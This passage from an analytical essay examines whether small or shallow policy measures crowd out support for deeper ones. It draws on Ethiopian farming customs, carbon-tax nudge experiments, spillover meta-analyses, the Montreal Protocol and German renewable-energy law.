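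The government had divided each municipality into groups of three sizes: 200 to 300 households, 50 to 100 households, and five neighbouring households. Membership was compulsory. The groups were supposed to pass on farming advice, monitor the use of fertiliser and improved seed, and encourage people to work together. They were based on where people lived, whereas Diddaro is based on whose fields adjoin, which is what matters when wild animals come for the crops. Some respondents said the groups had been used for political purposes, such as getting people to spy on one another. In some cases the groups replaced the customs by force, and they often damaged the trust that the customs had built.

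This matters for the advice to carry the customs up to the national level, because the government's groups already tried to organise collective work from above and did a good deal of the damage. A national version of Dado might do better if people could refuse to join. The map of chains shows that the local and national levels lack a connection, but not whether a new connection would support the custom or take it over.

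The same package of farm inputs apparently weakened two customs and strengthened a third, Diddaro. Respondents gave the rising cost of fertiliser, improved seed and agrochemicals as one reason why more households were joining it. A likely explanation is that herbicide does the work that neighbours used to do in Dado but doesn't keep animals out of a field, and a farmer who has spent more on a crop has more to lose if animals get in. If this is right, the effect on each custom depends less on how deep the change is than on whether it meets the need that had brought people together or makes that need more pressing.

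### Whether shallow measures are necessary

The Jimma case shows that shallow changes can do harm at deeper levels. Dabard, Mann and Martín-López (2025) argue in *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations* that shallow measures are nonetheless necessary for transformative change, though not sufficient. They reason that concrete results give a project milestones, chances to learn and new partners, whereas a project that only tries to change people's outlook has little to build on. Their argument is close to Weick's for small wins, but they support it with a survey.

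They studied 129 local projects in two biosphere reserves, which are regions that UNESCO designates as models of conservation and sustainable development. Schorfheide-Chorin, north of Berlin, had 68 of the projects, and Fontainebleau-Gâtinais, south of Paris, had 61. In each reserve they asked 17 well-informed people to identify innovative projects, and then surveyed a representative of each project. They sorted the projects into groups with similar results and compared the groups.

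The group with the most transformative potential, which Dabard and colleagues call Participative Transformation Governance, existed only in the German reserve. One of its projects, aimed at climate-friendly public transport, combined a shallow intervention, rearranging bus timetables to suit residents and tourists, with a deep one, working with towns, transport companies and the tourist trade on a joint plan across administrative boundaries. A guide in the same reserve offered nature walks and workshops to change how people see nature. Dabard and colleagues regard work like this as deep, but the group it belonged to did little to spread its results.

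The claim that shallow measures are insufficient follows largely from how Dabard and colleagues scored projects. They measured transformative potential by the depth of a project's results and its strategies for spreading them. A project with only shallow results could not score well on depth. Depth also affects the score for spreading, since the most ambitious strategies consist of changing values and rules. A group of shallow projects would therefore have scored low even if half of them had later led to new laws.

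The scoring doesn't guarantee that shallow measures are necessary for a group to be highly transformative, so the data can test that claim. A single highly transformative group with no shallow measures would count against it. The article's text and summary table disagree about two of the nine groups, so whether such a group exists depends on whether you follow the text or the table.

| Group of projects | Depth in the text | Depth in the summary table | Potential to spread |
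| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participative governance (Germany) | Shallow and deep | Deep | Strong |
| New sectors (Germany) | Shallow and deep | Shallow and deep | Limited |
| Entrepreneurs (Germany) | Deep | Deep | Limited |
| Social innovations (Germany) | Deep | Deep | Limited |
| Services (Germany) | Shallow | Shallow | Limited |
| New sectors (France) | Shallow and deep | Shallow and deep | Limited |
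| Entrepreneurs (France) | Shallow and deep | Shallow and deep | Spreads by changing values |
| Social innovations (France) | Shallow and deep | Deep | Limited |
| Services (France) | Shallow | Shallow | Limited |

The claim holds if the text is right, because two of the five groups that combined shallow and deep measures had more than limited potential to spread, and neither of the two groups with only deep measures did. It fails if the summary table is right, because there the most transformative group had only deep measures. The bus timetables suggest that the text is closer to the truth, at least for that project.

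The discussion is also confusing because it uses the French entrepreneurs as an example of focusing on deep measures and lacking shallow ones. But the results and the summary table list both shallow and deep measures for them, including the sale of organic food from local farms. "French" may be a mistake for "German" here.

The top group was also very small. Its published percentages are 33, 50, 67, 83 and 100, which are all rounded sixths, so it probably had six projects. The percentages for the other German groups fit 11, 11, 23 and 17 projects, which together with six make the reserve's 68. So the best evidence that shallow measures are necessary seems to come from about six projects.

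Those six also involved many kinds of organisation and some of the best-connected people in the region, which could explain their success even if the shallow measures contributed nothing. A project backed by several town halls and a transport company can change a timetable and negotiate a regional plan without either one causing the other. Dabard and colleagues present such networks as a condition for transformation, and they may well be right, but the networks make it harder to isolate the effect of the shallow measures.

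The answers came from the projects' own representatives, who had reason to describe their work as ambitious. As Dabard and colleagues acknowledge, the answers also came from a single survey, so they can't show whether the timetable came before the plan or whether any project's influence later spread as intended.

The word "necessary" can also mean two different things here. It can mean that a deep measure must eventually lead to shallow changes, as a joint transport plan achieves nothing unless it eventually changes some buses. That is true of deep measures in general, and a study of 129 projects is hardly needed to establish it. It can also mean, as in the opening claim, that changing the buses first makes the plan more likely. Dabard and colleagues suggest this too when they write of shallow measures paving the way, but they leave how to get from shallow measures to deep ones for later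 research.

### Who decides what counts as deep

The text and the table may disagree partly because depth is hard to judge. Another research team classified the same measures in two ways and got quite different results.

For *Factors impacting antimicrobial resistance in the South East Asian food system*, Lambraki, Chadag and colleagues (2023) brought together 18 experts on medicine, farming, food and the environment. In two workshops and two interviews, the experts drew a diagram of the causes of antimicrobial resistance, the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs used against them. The diagram had 98 factors and 362 connections between them, and the experts proposed ten places to intervene.

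The researchers then sorted the ten places by depth. Their tables list five as shallow and five as deep under the published scheme of Abson and colleagues. By the researchers' own judgement, two were shallow and eight were deep. The three that moved from shallow to deep were all feedbacks: the regulation of antibiotics and its enforcement, how doctors and others prescribe them, and the treatment of waste and wastewater.

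The two classifications agree on seven places out of ten. Two people sorting the places at random, one calling five of them deep and the other eight, would agree on five on average. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.4, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ten items are too few for a precise estimate. Because one team produced both classifications, kappa also doesn't measure how far independent teams would differ.

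Lambraki and colleagues moved a measure to the deep group when they expected its effects to be large. They reasoned that strict rules on antibiotics would alter practices in hospitals, on farms and among the public, that better sanitation would reduce infections everywhere, and that the experts' proposals together might change the behaviour of the whole system. They left green buffers, planted around farms and waterways to hold back pollution, in the shallow group, partly because a buffer may protect only the area around it.

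Some items fit more than one category. One of the researchers' tables lists wastewater treatment as a self-correcting feedback, but their discussion treats it as a matter of physical stocks and flows, which the published scheme counts as a parameter. They class a ban on selling antibiotics over the counter as a feedback, although rules belong to design on Meadows's list, so they could have called it deep without departing from the scheme. They class research on alternatives such as vaccines as shallow when it is an item in the national budget but deep when it is "research, development and innovation", even though a vaccine programme needs both the money and the research.

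*Leverage points to foster human–nature connectedness in cultural landscapes* similarly argues that the variety of fields, hedges and woods in a landscape is rooted in material things, such as the amount of land people use for each purpose. The paper says this variety becomes a deep leverage point because it influences so many of the ways people relate to nature.

If researchers define depth by the size of the effect, nobody can test the opening claim. Any parameter that led to a great change would count as deep, and only parameters that led to nothing would count as shallow. Deep interventions would also be more powerful by definition. To test either idea, researchers have to classify a measure by what it acts on, before they know its effects. Herbicide use in Jimma should still count as a parameter even though it helped to undermine a custom, because reclassifying it as deep would leave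 nothing surprising to explain.

Classifying measures by what they act on also has difficulties. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, argues that leverage depends on who is acting. A policymaker can change a system's rules much more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better to look for a weaker leverage point within reach. He also argues that leverage is fractal, meaning that each part of a system is itself a system with its own leverage points.

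Fertiliser in Ethiopia is an example of both. For a ministry, the amount that farmers use is a number to increase. Some farmers in the survey said that officials had forced them to use the new products, so for them using fertiliser was a rule. The same measure is therefore a parameter in the national system but closer to design in the village. Riechers and colleagues partly deal with this by recording the level of government at which each element operates. It would also help to record whose point of view the depth refers to.

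### Timing and spread

A map of chains shows a system at one moment, and it can be hard to tell which. The caption to the Jimma map describes the national chain as inefficient locally because the customs mostly counteract it. In the text, however, Riechers and colleagues write that the national chain is now wearing the customs away. Both could be true if the customs resisted at first and then began to weaken, but the map doesn't show dates or delays.

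The national strategy that set the goal of higher productivity dates from 1995. The new system of farm advice began in the mid-1990s, and further plans followed in 2003 and 2010. Households surveyed in 2018 said that Dado and Dabo had declined over the previous ten years while fertiliser and herbicide had spread. From this rough sequence, the dominant chain seems to have grown mostly from deep to shallow. The government chose a goal, changed how it organised farm advice, and then got more farmers to use the new products. Riechers and colleagues' own example is thus evidence that a determined government can start with deep changes, at least where few people can oppose it.

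For change in the other direction, they cite another study from southwestern Ethiopia. Manlosa, Schultner and colleagues, in *Leverage points for improving gender equality and human well-being*, found that visible gender gaps had narrowed, with more women taking part in public activities, and that this helped to enable further changes. But these visible changes came after changes in formal institutions, which are part of the system's design. The case therefore supports the idea that shallow changes can pass on the effects of a deeper one. It doesn't show whether shallow changes can start the process themselves.

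Lambraki and colleagues also suggest that easier measures, such as investing more in research and enforcing rules on antibiotics, could shift mindsets and so make deeper changes possible. This is expert judgement with no observed case to support it, and they themselves classify enforcing rules as a deep measure.

Riechers and colleagues' article does not give an order for the four kinds of intervention. The closest it has is a remark that a system copes better with the loss of a powerful element if alternatives already exist. This would favour strengthening the alternative chain before attacking the dominant one. In Jimma, it would mean making sure that farmers could rely on shared labour and affordable inputs before anyone dismantled the advisory service. This sounds sensible as a way to avoid a collapse, but it leaves open whether a stronger alternative makes people more willing to give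 up the dominant chain, or makes the dominant chain more tolerable and so prolongs it.

The method also has no rule for when a shallow change will spread to other depths. The farmers' answers suggest one, though nobody has tested it. People keep up a custom, campaign or institution because it meets some need. A shallow change that meets the need in another way will weaken it, as herbicide seems to have weakened Dado, while a change that makes the need more pressing will strengthen it, as expensive inputs seem to have strengthened Diddaro. A change that does neither will probably have no effect on it. Applying this rule to the conservation example would mean asking why people join the campaign for legal standing. If they joined mainly to protect land, a higher reserve target gives them some of what they want, and they may leave. If they joined because they object to treating animals as property,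 the target should make little difference to them.

Researchers could test the rule in Jimma fairly easily. Herbicide probably reached some municipalities years earlier than others, depending on roads and traders. If the rule is right, Dado, but not Diddaro, should have declined first where herbicide arrived first. Researchers would also need to know when each municipality got its official household groups, because if the government sent out advisers and herbicide together, they could not separate the two effects.

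## Experiments on whether small measures weaken support for larger ones

The Ethiopian government reorganised farm advice and promoted new farm products in the same years, so it is hard to tell how each affected the labour-sharing customs. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who encounters a small measure. Most of these experiments are surveys about climate policy. Researchers tell only some respondents about a weak measure and ask everyone about a strong one, to see whether hearing about the weak measure reduces support for the strong one.

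The strong measure in these experiments is usually a carbon tax, which Meadows would have put at the bottom of her list of leverage points, with other numerical settings. The experiments therefore compare weak measures with strong ones more than shallow ones with deep ones. They still test the central idea of the absorption claim, that a modest measure satisfies people too soon.

### A green default and a carbon tax

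A nudge steers people towards one choice without forbidding or taxing the others. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped to popularise nudges, addressed the worry that they might replace stronger policies. He pointed out that the only source anyone had cited for this worry was a newspaper article co-written by the economist George Loewenstein. Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that this lack of evidence led them to test the claim. They published six experiments in 2019 as *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*.

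They began with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone read about a tax of 40 dollars per ton of carbon and a nudge that would make electricity companies enrol their customers in a renewable energy plan, which customers could leave. Respondents then imagined that they were policymakers. Half of them chose between the tax and no policy, and 70 percent of this group chose the tax. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 percent of this group adopted the tax, even though they could have adopted the nudge as well.

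The later experiments repeated the test with variations. In some, respondents decided on one policy before reading about the other, and the researchers varied which came first.

| Experiment | Respondents compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it (%) | Support with the nudge, or after it (%) | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A: basic version | 201 | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 |
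| 1B: same version again | 401 | 71.9 | 63.4 | 8.5 |
| 1B: tax described as costly | 399 | 45.5 | 37.7 | 7.8 |
| 2: tax described as costly | 402 | 45.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3A: order varied | 409 | 60.9 | 42.5 | 18.4 |
| 3B: order varied, policy school alumni | 321 | 76.2 | 59.0 | 17.2 |
| 4: order varied | 379 | 69.5 | 60.4 | 9.1 |

Support fell in all seven comparisons. But with about 200 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of up to ten points, and three of the drops are smaller than that. Experiment 2 and the costly version of 1B used the same nudge and the same description of the tax, yet one drop was more than twice the other. Chance could explain that difference too, so 19 points is not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

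Hagmann and colleagues also pooled their climate results and got a standardised effect (d) of 0.30, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.30 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ. On a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, it is about 0.5, so a d of 0.30 is a gap of about 15 percentage points.

The pooled figure comes from people who were mostly paid 50 cents to answer questions about hypothetical policies. The researchers did rule out some simpler explanations, such as a general dislike of adopting two policies at once. Support for the carbon tax was 44 percent with or without a nudge about retirement savings. Deciding on the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge either, which stayed at about 86 percent in every order. The pattern also appeared in retirement policy, where support for expanding Social Security, the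 American public pension, fell from 59 to 41 percent when respondents had first considered automatic enrolment in a savings plan.

In experiment 3A, the nudge removed about 30 percent of the support for the carbon tax, the same share that the invented measure removed at the start of the earlier worked example.

Policy expertise did little to prevent the effect. For experiment 3B, the researchers emailed 4,455 alumni of a public policy school, and 641 finished the survey. More than half of the respondents had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Respondents' support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points, and their support for expanding Social Security fell by 10, though the second drop could be due to chance. They also rated the carbon tax slightly less effective than the nudge, although the researchers regard the tax as far more effective. About 41 percent had taken a graduate course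 in behavioural economics, the field that promotes nudges, which may have raised their opinion of the nudge.

### Whether honesty about the nudge restores support

If people overestimate the nudge's effect, correcting them should restore support for the carbon tax. In the last experiment, some respondents read that the green default would have a small effect and that most carbon emissions come from other sources. Others read that the government could use the revenue from the tax to cut other taxes. Both groups considered the nudge before the tax.

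Support for the tax was 70 percent among people who considered the tax first and 60 percent among people who considered the nudge first and got no extra information. It was 72 percent after the information about the nudge and 73 percent after the information about revenue. Telling people that the nudge did little barely reduced support for it, which was 79 percent with that information and 82 percent without it. Carnegie Mellon University reported in its announcement of the results that the nudge no longer displaced support for the tax when people got either kind of information, and quoted Ho as saying that governments can use nudges safely if they set realistic expectations.

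The result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because the researchers did not give the extra information to anyone who considered the tax first. News that other taxes might fall would probably make a carbon tax more popular even if no one had mentioned a nudge. If that news alone added 10 points, support without the nudge would be 80 percent, and the 73 percent in the experiment would mean that the nudge still lowered support by 7 points. The information about the nudge is a better test, but the statement that most emissions come from elsewhere is also an argument for a tax that covers those other sources.

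Even if candour works, a minister who has just launched a reserve target is unlikely to announce how few species it will save. Campaigners for the stronger measure could do so instead, and the experiment suggests that they could do it without damaging the weak one.

### Reminders of what people already do

The weak measure can also be something people do themselves. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan, where households had cut their electricity use after the Fukushima nuclear accident. He asked a random selection of them to report their energy-saving steps. These people were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the difference was larger among those who reported more steps. Werfel attributes this to reporting the steps, which he says made progress seem sufficient.

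Participants had made any energy savings before the survey, so the experiment measured the effect of remembering those efforts. It can't show whether the savings themselves had changed anyone's politics. Campaigns that congratulate people on their recycling similarly remind them of what they have already done.

Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown's *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports a similar result from an experiment in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, 1,846 owners of small rural properties took part, some of whom read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste. The text reduced support for climate policy, such as higher petrol and diesel prices, more than it reduced support for policies to protect biodiversity. As in the American experiment with the retirement nudge, a small measure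 seems mainly to compete with larger measures against the same problem.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber, however, conclude in *Moderating spillover* (2021) that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely harms support for climate policy and can increase it. They found harm only under certain conditions, such as when the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals and not on industry. The Japanese and New Zealand results fit this condition, since a carbon tax and a higher petrol price both cost households money. People who have already made an effort may feel they have done their share.

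Hagmann and colleagues' experiment 1B fits less well. Respondents who read that the tax would raise the price of heating, transport and electricity liked it much less, but the nudge reduced their support by about the same amount as it did for everyone else. However, the milder description also mentioned that individuals would pay, so the experiment did not test a tax that falls only on companies.

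Individual effort can also make people more willing to support government policy. climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy* suggests that people need to believe their efforts matter while remembering that these efforts can't solve the whole problem. Nobody has found a reliable way to produce both beliefs at once.

### When companies regulate themselves

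Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent a strict law by adopting a modest rule of their own. In experiments, they presented voters, activists and government officials with voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

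The activists' responses are especially useful evidence because, unlike most survey respondents, activists push for reforms. Malhotra and colleagues reached them with the help of Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation. If a voluntary programme reassures Audubon supporters as well as the general public, a company's modest effort could reduce pressure for reform as well as shift public opinion.

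In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra describes such programmes as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that a company is dealing with the problem, so that a burdensome law seems unnecessary. His example is stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. By adopting them, the industry may head off a new tax.

Some of the fall in demand for strict rules may not be absorption, because a programme that cuts pollution leaves less pollution for a law to address. Working out how much is absorption requires comparing the fall in demand with what the programme achieves.

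That full participation matters suggests people treat a programme as a substitute for a law when, like a law, it covers the whole industry. A scheme that half an industry ignores leaves a gap for government to fill. The same would apply to voluntary commitments by AI companies, which should reassure the public more if every leading developer signs.

Corporate action may also increase support for a law by drawing attention to a problem. In two other studies, announcements that companies had changed their practices could increase public support for laws requiring the same changes, depending on people's political orientation. Companies that already follow a rule may also want their competitors to face it. A voluntary measure is therefore most likely to delay a law if its sponsors present it as sufficient, and more likely to help if they call for the law themselves.

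### Pooled studies and larger tests

Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, combined 77 effects from 22 experimental and quasi-experimental studies to test whether people who take up one environmentally friendly behaviour become more or less likely to adopt others or to support policies. The average effect on intentions was small and positive, at 0.17. The effect was −0.03 on actual behaviour and −0.01 on policy support. An effect of −0.01 would lower support in an evenly divided public by about half a percentage point.

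That is about a thirtieth of the effect Hagmann and colleagues measured, but the two figures don't contradict each other. Most of the studies Maki and colleagues combined begin with something a person does, such as saving energy at home, whereas in the nudge experiments people consider a government policy that claims to address the whole problem. Maki and colleagues' evidence also ends in 2017, before the nudge experiments came out, and a small part of it seems to concern policy support. Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, count 60 of the earlier meta-analysis's effects as concerning intentions and behaviour, which leaves 17 for policy support.

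Geiger and colleagues updated the analysis with 38 studies and 26,613 participants. They found strong evidence that changing one behaviour has no effect on other behaviours (an estimate of 0.01) and weak evidence that it has no effect on intentions (0.15). They did not include policy support, so the update has no figure to compare with the −0.01.

The researchers suggest that the average is near zero because two processes may cancel out. People who see themselves as environmentally friendly tend to act consistently with that image. Others may feel that a good deed entitles them to relax, an effect called moral licensing, although several attempts to reproduce it have raised doubts. Interventions that gave people reasons and left them free to choose had more positive side effects than those that relied on financial incentives. If a conservation ministry hopes that landowners will later support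 legal standing for species, this would favour explaining to them why species need a reserve over simply paying them for the land. But nobody has tested whether landowners' motives affect their votes.

Raimi (2022) reviewed the use of behavioural science in climate policy and concluded that crowding-out effects are often small and not inevitable, but still worth avoiding given the dangers of climate change. Raimi was one of Maki's co-authors, so this is not an independent second opinion.

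The clearest result in the other direction concerns solar geoengineering, proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Critics fear that people will stop caring about emissions if they think technology can deal with the heat. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, told some American respondents about geoengineering before asking them about a proposed national carbon tax. Those respondents were significantly more likely to support the tax than those who were not told. An experiment two years earlier by Raimi, Maki and others found that reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, by an amount that depended on how it was described.

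Larger tests found very little effect in either direction. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner ran an experiment with about 340,000 people on Facebook. Compared with ordinary messages about climate change, messages about geoengineering or about removing carbon dioxide from the air did not change people's willingness to support a large American environmental organisation. Only extreme messengers and extreme wording had an effect.

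*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* describes a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. Some participants read about geoengineering, some about climate change in general, and some about an unrelated topic. They could donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. The researchers also asked them about a carbon tax and whether they intended to reduce their own emissions. The researchers found no significant sign that reading about geoengineering reduced people's efforts compared with the other two groups.

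These two experiments deserve more weight than the earlier ones on geoengineering because they are large and record what people did as well as what they said. It is less clear whether their results apply to small reforms. A plan to dim the sun frightens many people, and fear may make a carbon tax look like the safer option. A green default is cheap, familiar and sounds like a solution. The rule suggested by the Jimma farmers' answers would predict this difference, because a green default satisfies the wish to see something done, while geoengineering may make that wish stronger.

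The evidence suggests that a weak measure is most likely to crowd out support for a stronger one when it addresses the same problem, seems adequate, and spares people a burden that the stronger one would impose. A weak measure that lacks one of these features probably poses less risk, but no experiment has varied all three together.

### The i-frame and the s-frame

The psychologist Nick Chater and Loewenstein made crowding out part of a broader criticism of their own field in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). Someone using the i-frame sees a social problem as the result of individual choices and tries to improve those choices, for example with better information or a nudge. Someone using the s-frame sees it as the result of the rules, prices and institutions within which people choose, and tries to change those.

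Chater and Loewenstein argue that interventions on individuals have usually had modest effects at best. Such interventions also imply that individuals are the problem, which draws attention and blame away from the system. Companies that profit from the present rules have an interest in encouraging this view, and Chater and Loewenstein think they have done so deliberately, citing BP's promotion of the personal carbon footprint as one example. Researchers who keep designing fixes for individuals may therefore be helping to protect the system, whatever their intentions. Chater and Loewenstein want researchers to work on designing systemic policies and winning support for them.

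The argument depends on whether attention to individuals reduces attention to the system. If it does, even a nudge that has a modest benefit by itself may do harm overall.

Thaler's 2017 objection is still the strongest reply, although he made it before the article appeared and Loewenstein has answered part of it with his own experiments. There is now evidence that survey respondents treat nudges as substitutes for taxes, but much less evidence that governments do. Showing that a nudge displaced a tax would require finding a government that was ready to adopt the tax and then settled for the nudge.

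Sparkman, Attari and Weber's results support a related reply, that thinking about individual behaviour is usually compatible with supporting a change of policy. Ho, one of the researchers who demonstrated the problem, suggests that governments use both nudges and taxes and be frank about what each can do. This assumes that whoever runs the nudge also wants the tax. A company that promotes individual responsibility to avoid regulation has no reason to mention the limits of individual action.

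The division between the frames can also be hard to apply. Hagmann and colleagues' nudge changed what customers would get if they did nothing, but it did so through a legal requirement on electricity companies. In the scheme of the four depths, that requirement is a rule and belongs to design, while the carbon tax is a parameter. Chater and Loewenstein would presumably still call the tax the more systemic measure because it changes prices throughout the economy. Their distinction concerns how much of the system a measure affects and who has to change, which is not the same as its depth.

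Chater and Loewenstein's warning is most convincing where someone benefits from the diversion. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments show that self-regulation can reduce demand for a law, which gives companies a motive to offer it. The household surveys show no comparable motive, only that people sometimes relax when reminded of what they have done. Loewenstein has worked on both the theory and the experiments, which is a reason to give extra weight to tests by other teams.

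### From a few minutes to several years

Almost all of these respondents answered within minutes of hearing about the weak measure. Because respondents were randomly assigned to hear about it, the experiments give strong evidence of its effect on first reactions. But most of the processes that would make the opening claim true take longer. Civil War veterans took years to organise around their pensions, and a reserve agency needs time to hire staff and survey species. The experiments also can't detect slow absorption, such as a campaign losing its lawyers over time.

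Nobody knows how long the 18-point drop in support for the carbon tax would last. It might disappear within a week, or grow as politicians claim credit for the nudge and newspapers lose interest. Unlike the public in a real debate, survey respondents also hear nothing from opponents of the tax or from campaigners who would call the nudge a distraction.

Average support can also hide a change among the people who matter most. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters support legal standing for species, and five of those 60 do all the campaigning. If a reserve target satisfied 18 lukewarm supporters enough that they stopped supporting legal standing, support would fall to 42 but the campaign would continue. If it satisfied only the five campaigners, support would fall to 55 and the campaign would end. Malhotra and colleagues' work with activists comes closest to measuring the loss of campaigners, but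 it records what activists want after reading about a programme, not whether they stop campaigning.

Experimenters could assign the weak measure to places instead of respondents. An electricity company that planned to introduce a green default in forty towns could choose twenty at random to go first. Researchers could then poll both sets of towns every six months, count the members and donations of local climate groups, and record how councils voted on stricter measures. If support fell in the early towns and recovered within a year, crowding out would be a temporary problem. A lasting fall in climate group membership would be much more serious, even if the polls had returned to normal.

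## Policies that began small and grew stricter

The slower processes behind the opening claim should be easier to see in the history of actual policies than in survey experiments, which end within minutes. A law can stay in force for decades, long enough for companies to build a business on it. Researchers can't rerun history without the early measure, but they can check whether each step helped bring about the next.

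In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues modelled how early climate policies might lead to stricter ones. According to their longer report from the year before, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), researchers making a convincing case must identify a barrier to stricter policy, show exactly how the earlier measure lowered it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. The barriers they consider are high costs, opposition from organised interests, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will benefit without contributing. They admit that each link is very hard to establish rigorously.

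### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy this ozone, as do halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. They agreed on limits in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

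The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), a British printing of the treaty, contains the original terms. Industrial countries had to hold consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it to 20 percent below that level from July 1993 and 50 percent below it from July 1998. They also had to freeze use of three halons from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer.

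The Montreal Protocol's original limits could not have solved the problem. One of the main CFCs stays in the air for about a century, so halving emissions slows the build-up without stopping it. But a United Nations handbook records that the parties changed the treaty in London in June 1990, in Nairobi a year later and in Copenhagen in November 1992. In London, they agreed that industrial countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Within about five years of agreeing to halve consumption, they had agreed to end it by an earlier date.

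| Step | Depth | What helped to bring about the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1987: freeze, then cuts of 20 and 50 percent | Parameters | Producers expected a shrinking market and developed substitutes |
| 1987: expert panels, votes to tighten the cuts, limits on trade | Design, including a rule that created a self-reinforcing feedback | New evidence reached governments that could act on it, and staying outside became costly |
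| 1990: end of CFCs by 2000, more chemicals, a fund for developing countries | Parameters and design | More countries joined, and substitutes came into use |
| 1992: end of CFCs by 1996, more chemicals | Parameters | Later meetings kept adding chemicals |

The Montreal Protocol made it routine to tighten limits. From 1990, the parties had to review the limits at least every four years, using panels of experts on science, the environment, technology and economics. They could then tighten the limits on any listed chemical. If they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority was enough, provided that it accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, six months after they received notice. By comparison, the protocol itself took more than fifteen months after signing to come into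 force.

The voting rules also made the 50 percent cut hard to stop. It would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the limits needed the support of countries with a smaller share of consumption than cancelling the cut did. The treaty also let any country set stricter limits, so a weak common rule could not pre-empt them.

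The Montreal Protocol's trade rules were aimed at countries that stayed outside the treaty. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members. From 1993, members could also no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption. Suppose a country makes 100 tons of CFCs and sells 20 of them to a non-member. Before 1993 its official consumption is 80 tons, and afterwards it is 100. If its limit is 80, it has to cut production by 20 tons, either by giving up the sale or by using less at home.

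Each country that joined left non-members with fewer suppliers and customers, which gave them a stronger reason to join. China and India were not among the original signatories but joined in the early 1990s. But the London meeting had created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, so it's hard to tell how much the trade rules contributed.

The early limits probably made substitutes more attractive too. Before 1987, few buyers wanted a replacement that cost more than CFCs. The falling limit made CFCs scarce, and producers could see roughly how fast the market would shrink. Users could also begin with the easy cases, because countries counted the five CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. A country that used 100 tons of CFC-11, with a weight of 1, and 100 tons of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8, had a starting level of 180. It could halve this by giving up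 all its CFC-113 and only 10 tons of its CFC-11. This choice ended when the limit fell to zero, but by then industry had more experience with replacements.

In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Companies like DuPont were well placed to sell the replacements, so a stricter treaty would enlarge the market for them. Landowners who earn a premium price for protecting wildlife are in the opposite position, because they lose that premium when everyone has to protect wildlife.

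New scientific findings could also explain the move from a 50 percent cut to a ban. By 1988 researchers had tied the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica to CFCs, and a scientific panel had reported losses over the northern hemisphere. DuPont made its announcement days after that report. Pressure for a ban therefore grew between 1987 and 1990 for reasons that had little to do with the 50 percent cut, and governments might have agreed on a ban without the cut. The review procedure probably saved them time, but how much is unknown because there is no comparable treaty without one.

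The deeper elements of the Montreal Protocol were in place before its first cut took effect. The 1987 preamble already gave the "ultimate objective" of eliminating ozone-depleting emissions, as far as science, technology and economics allowed, and the parties had also agreed on trade rules and a procedure for revising the limits. In 1990 and 1992 they mostly changed the numbers. The protocol is therefore good evidence that a weak limit can become a strict one, but the goal, the trade rules and the revision procedure helped a great deal. A government that copied only the 50 percent cut would have no strong reason to expect the same result.

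### German payments for renewable power

A German law of December 1990 required electricity companies to buy renewable power at a set share of the retail price, which was 90 percent for wind and solar. This kind of guaranteed payment for power fed into the grid is called a feed-in tariff. The duty to buy was a modest change of design, and the rate was a parameter.

The Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 went much further. It gave producers a fixed price for many years, with a different rate for each technology, and guaranteed them a grid connection and a buyer for everything they produced. The government set no limit on how much they could build. Solar power then needed support of about 500 euros per megawatt-hour, many times the price of power from coal or gas.

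| Step | Depth | What helped to bring about the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990: duty to buy renewable power | Design and parameters | Producers and officials gained experience |
| 2000: long-term fixed prices, guaranteed access to the grid | Design and parameters | Costs fell, and new investors and manufacturers supported the policy |
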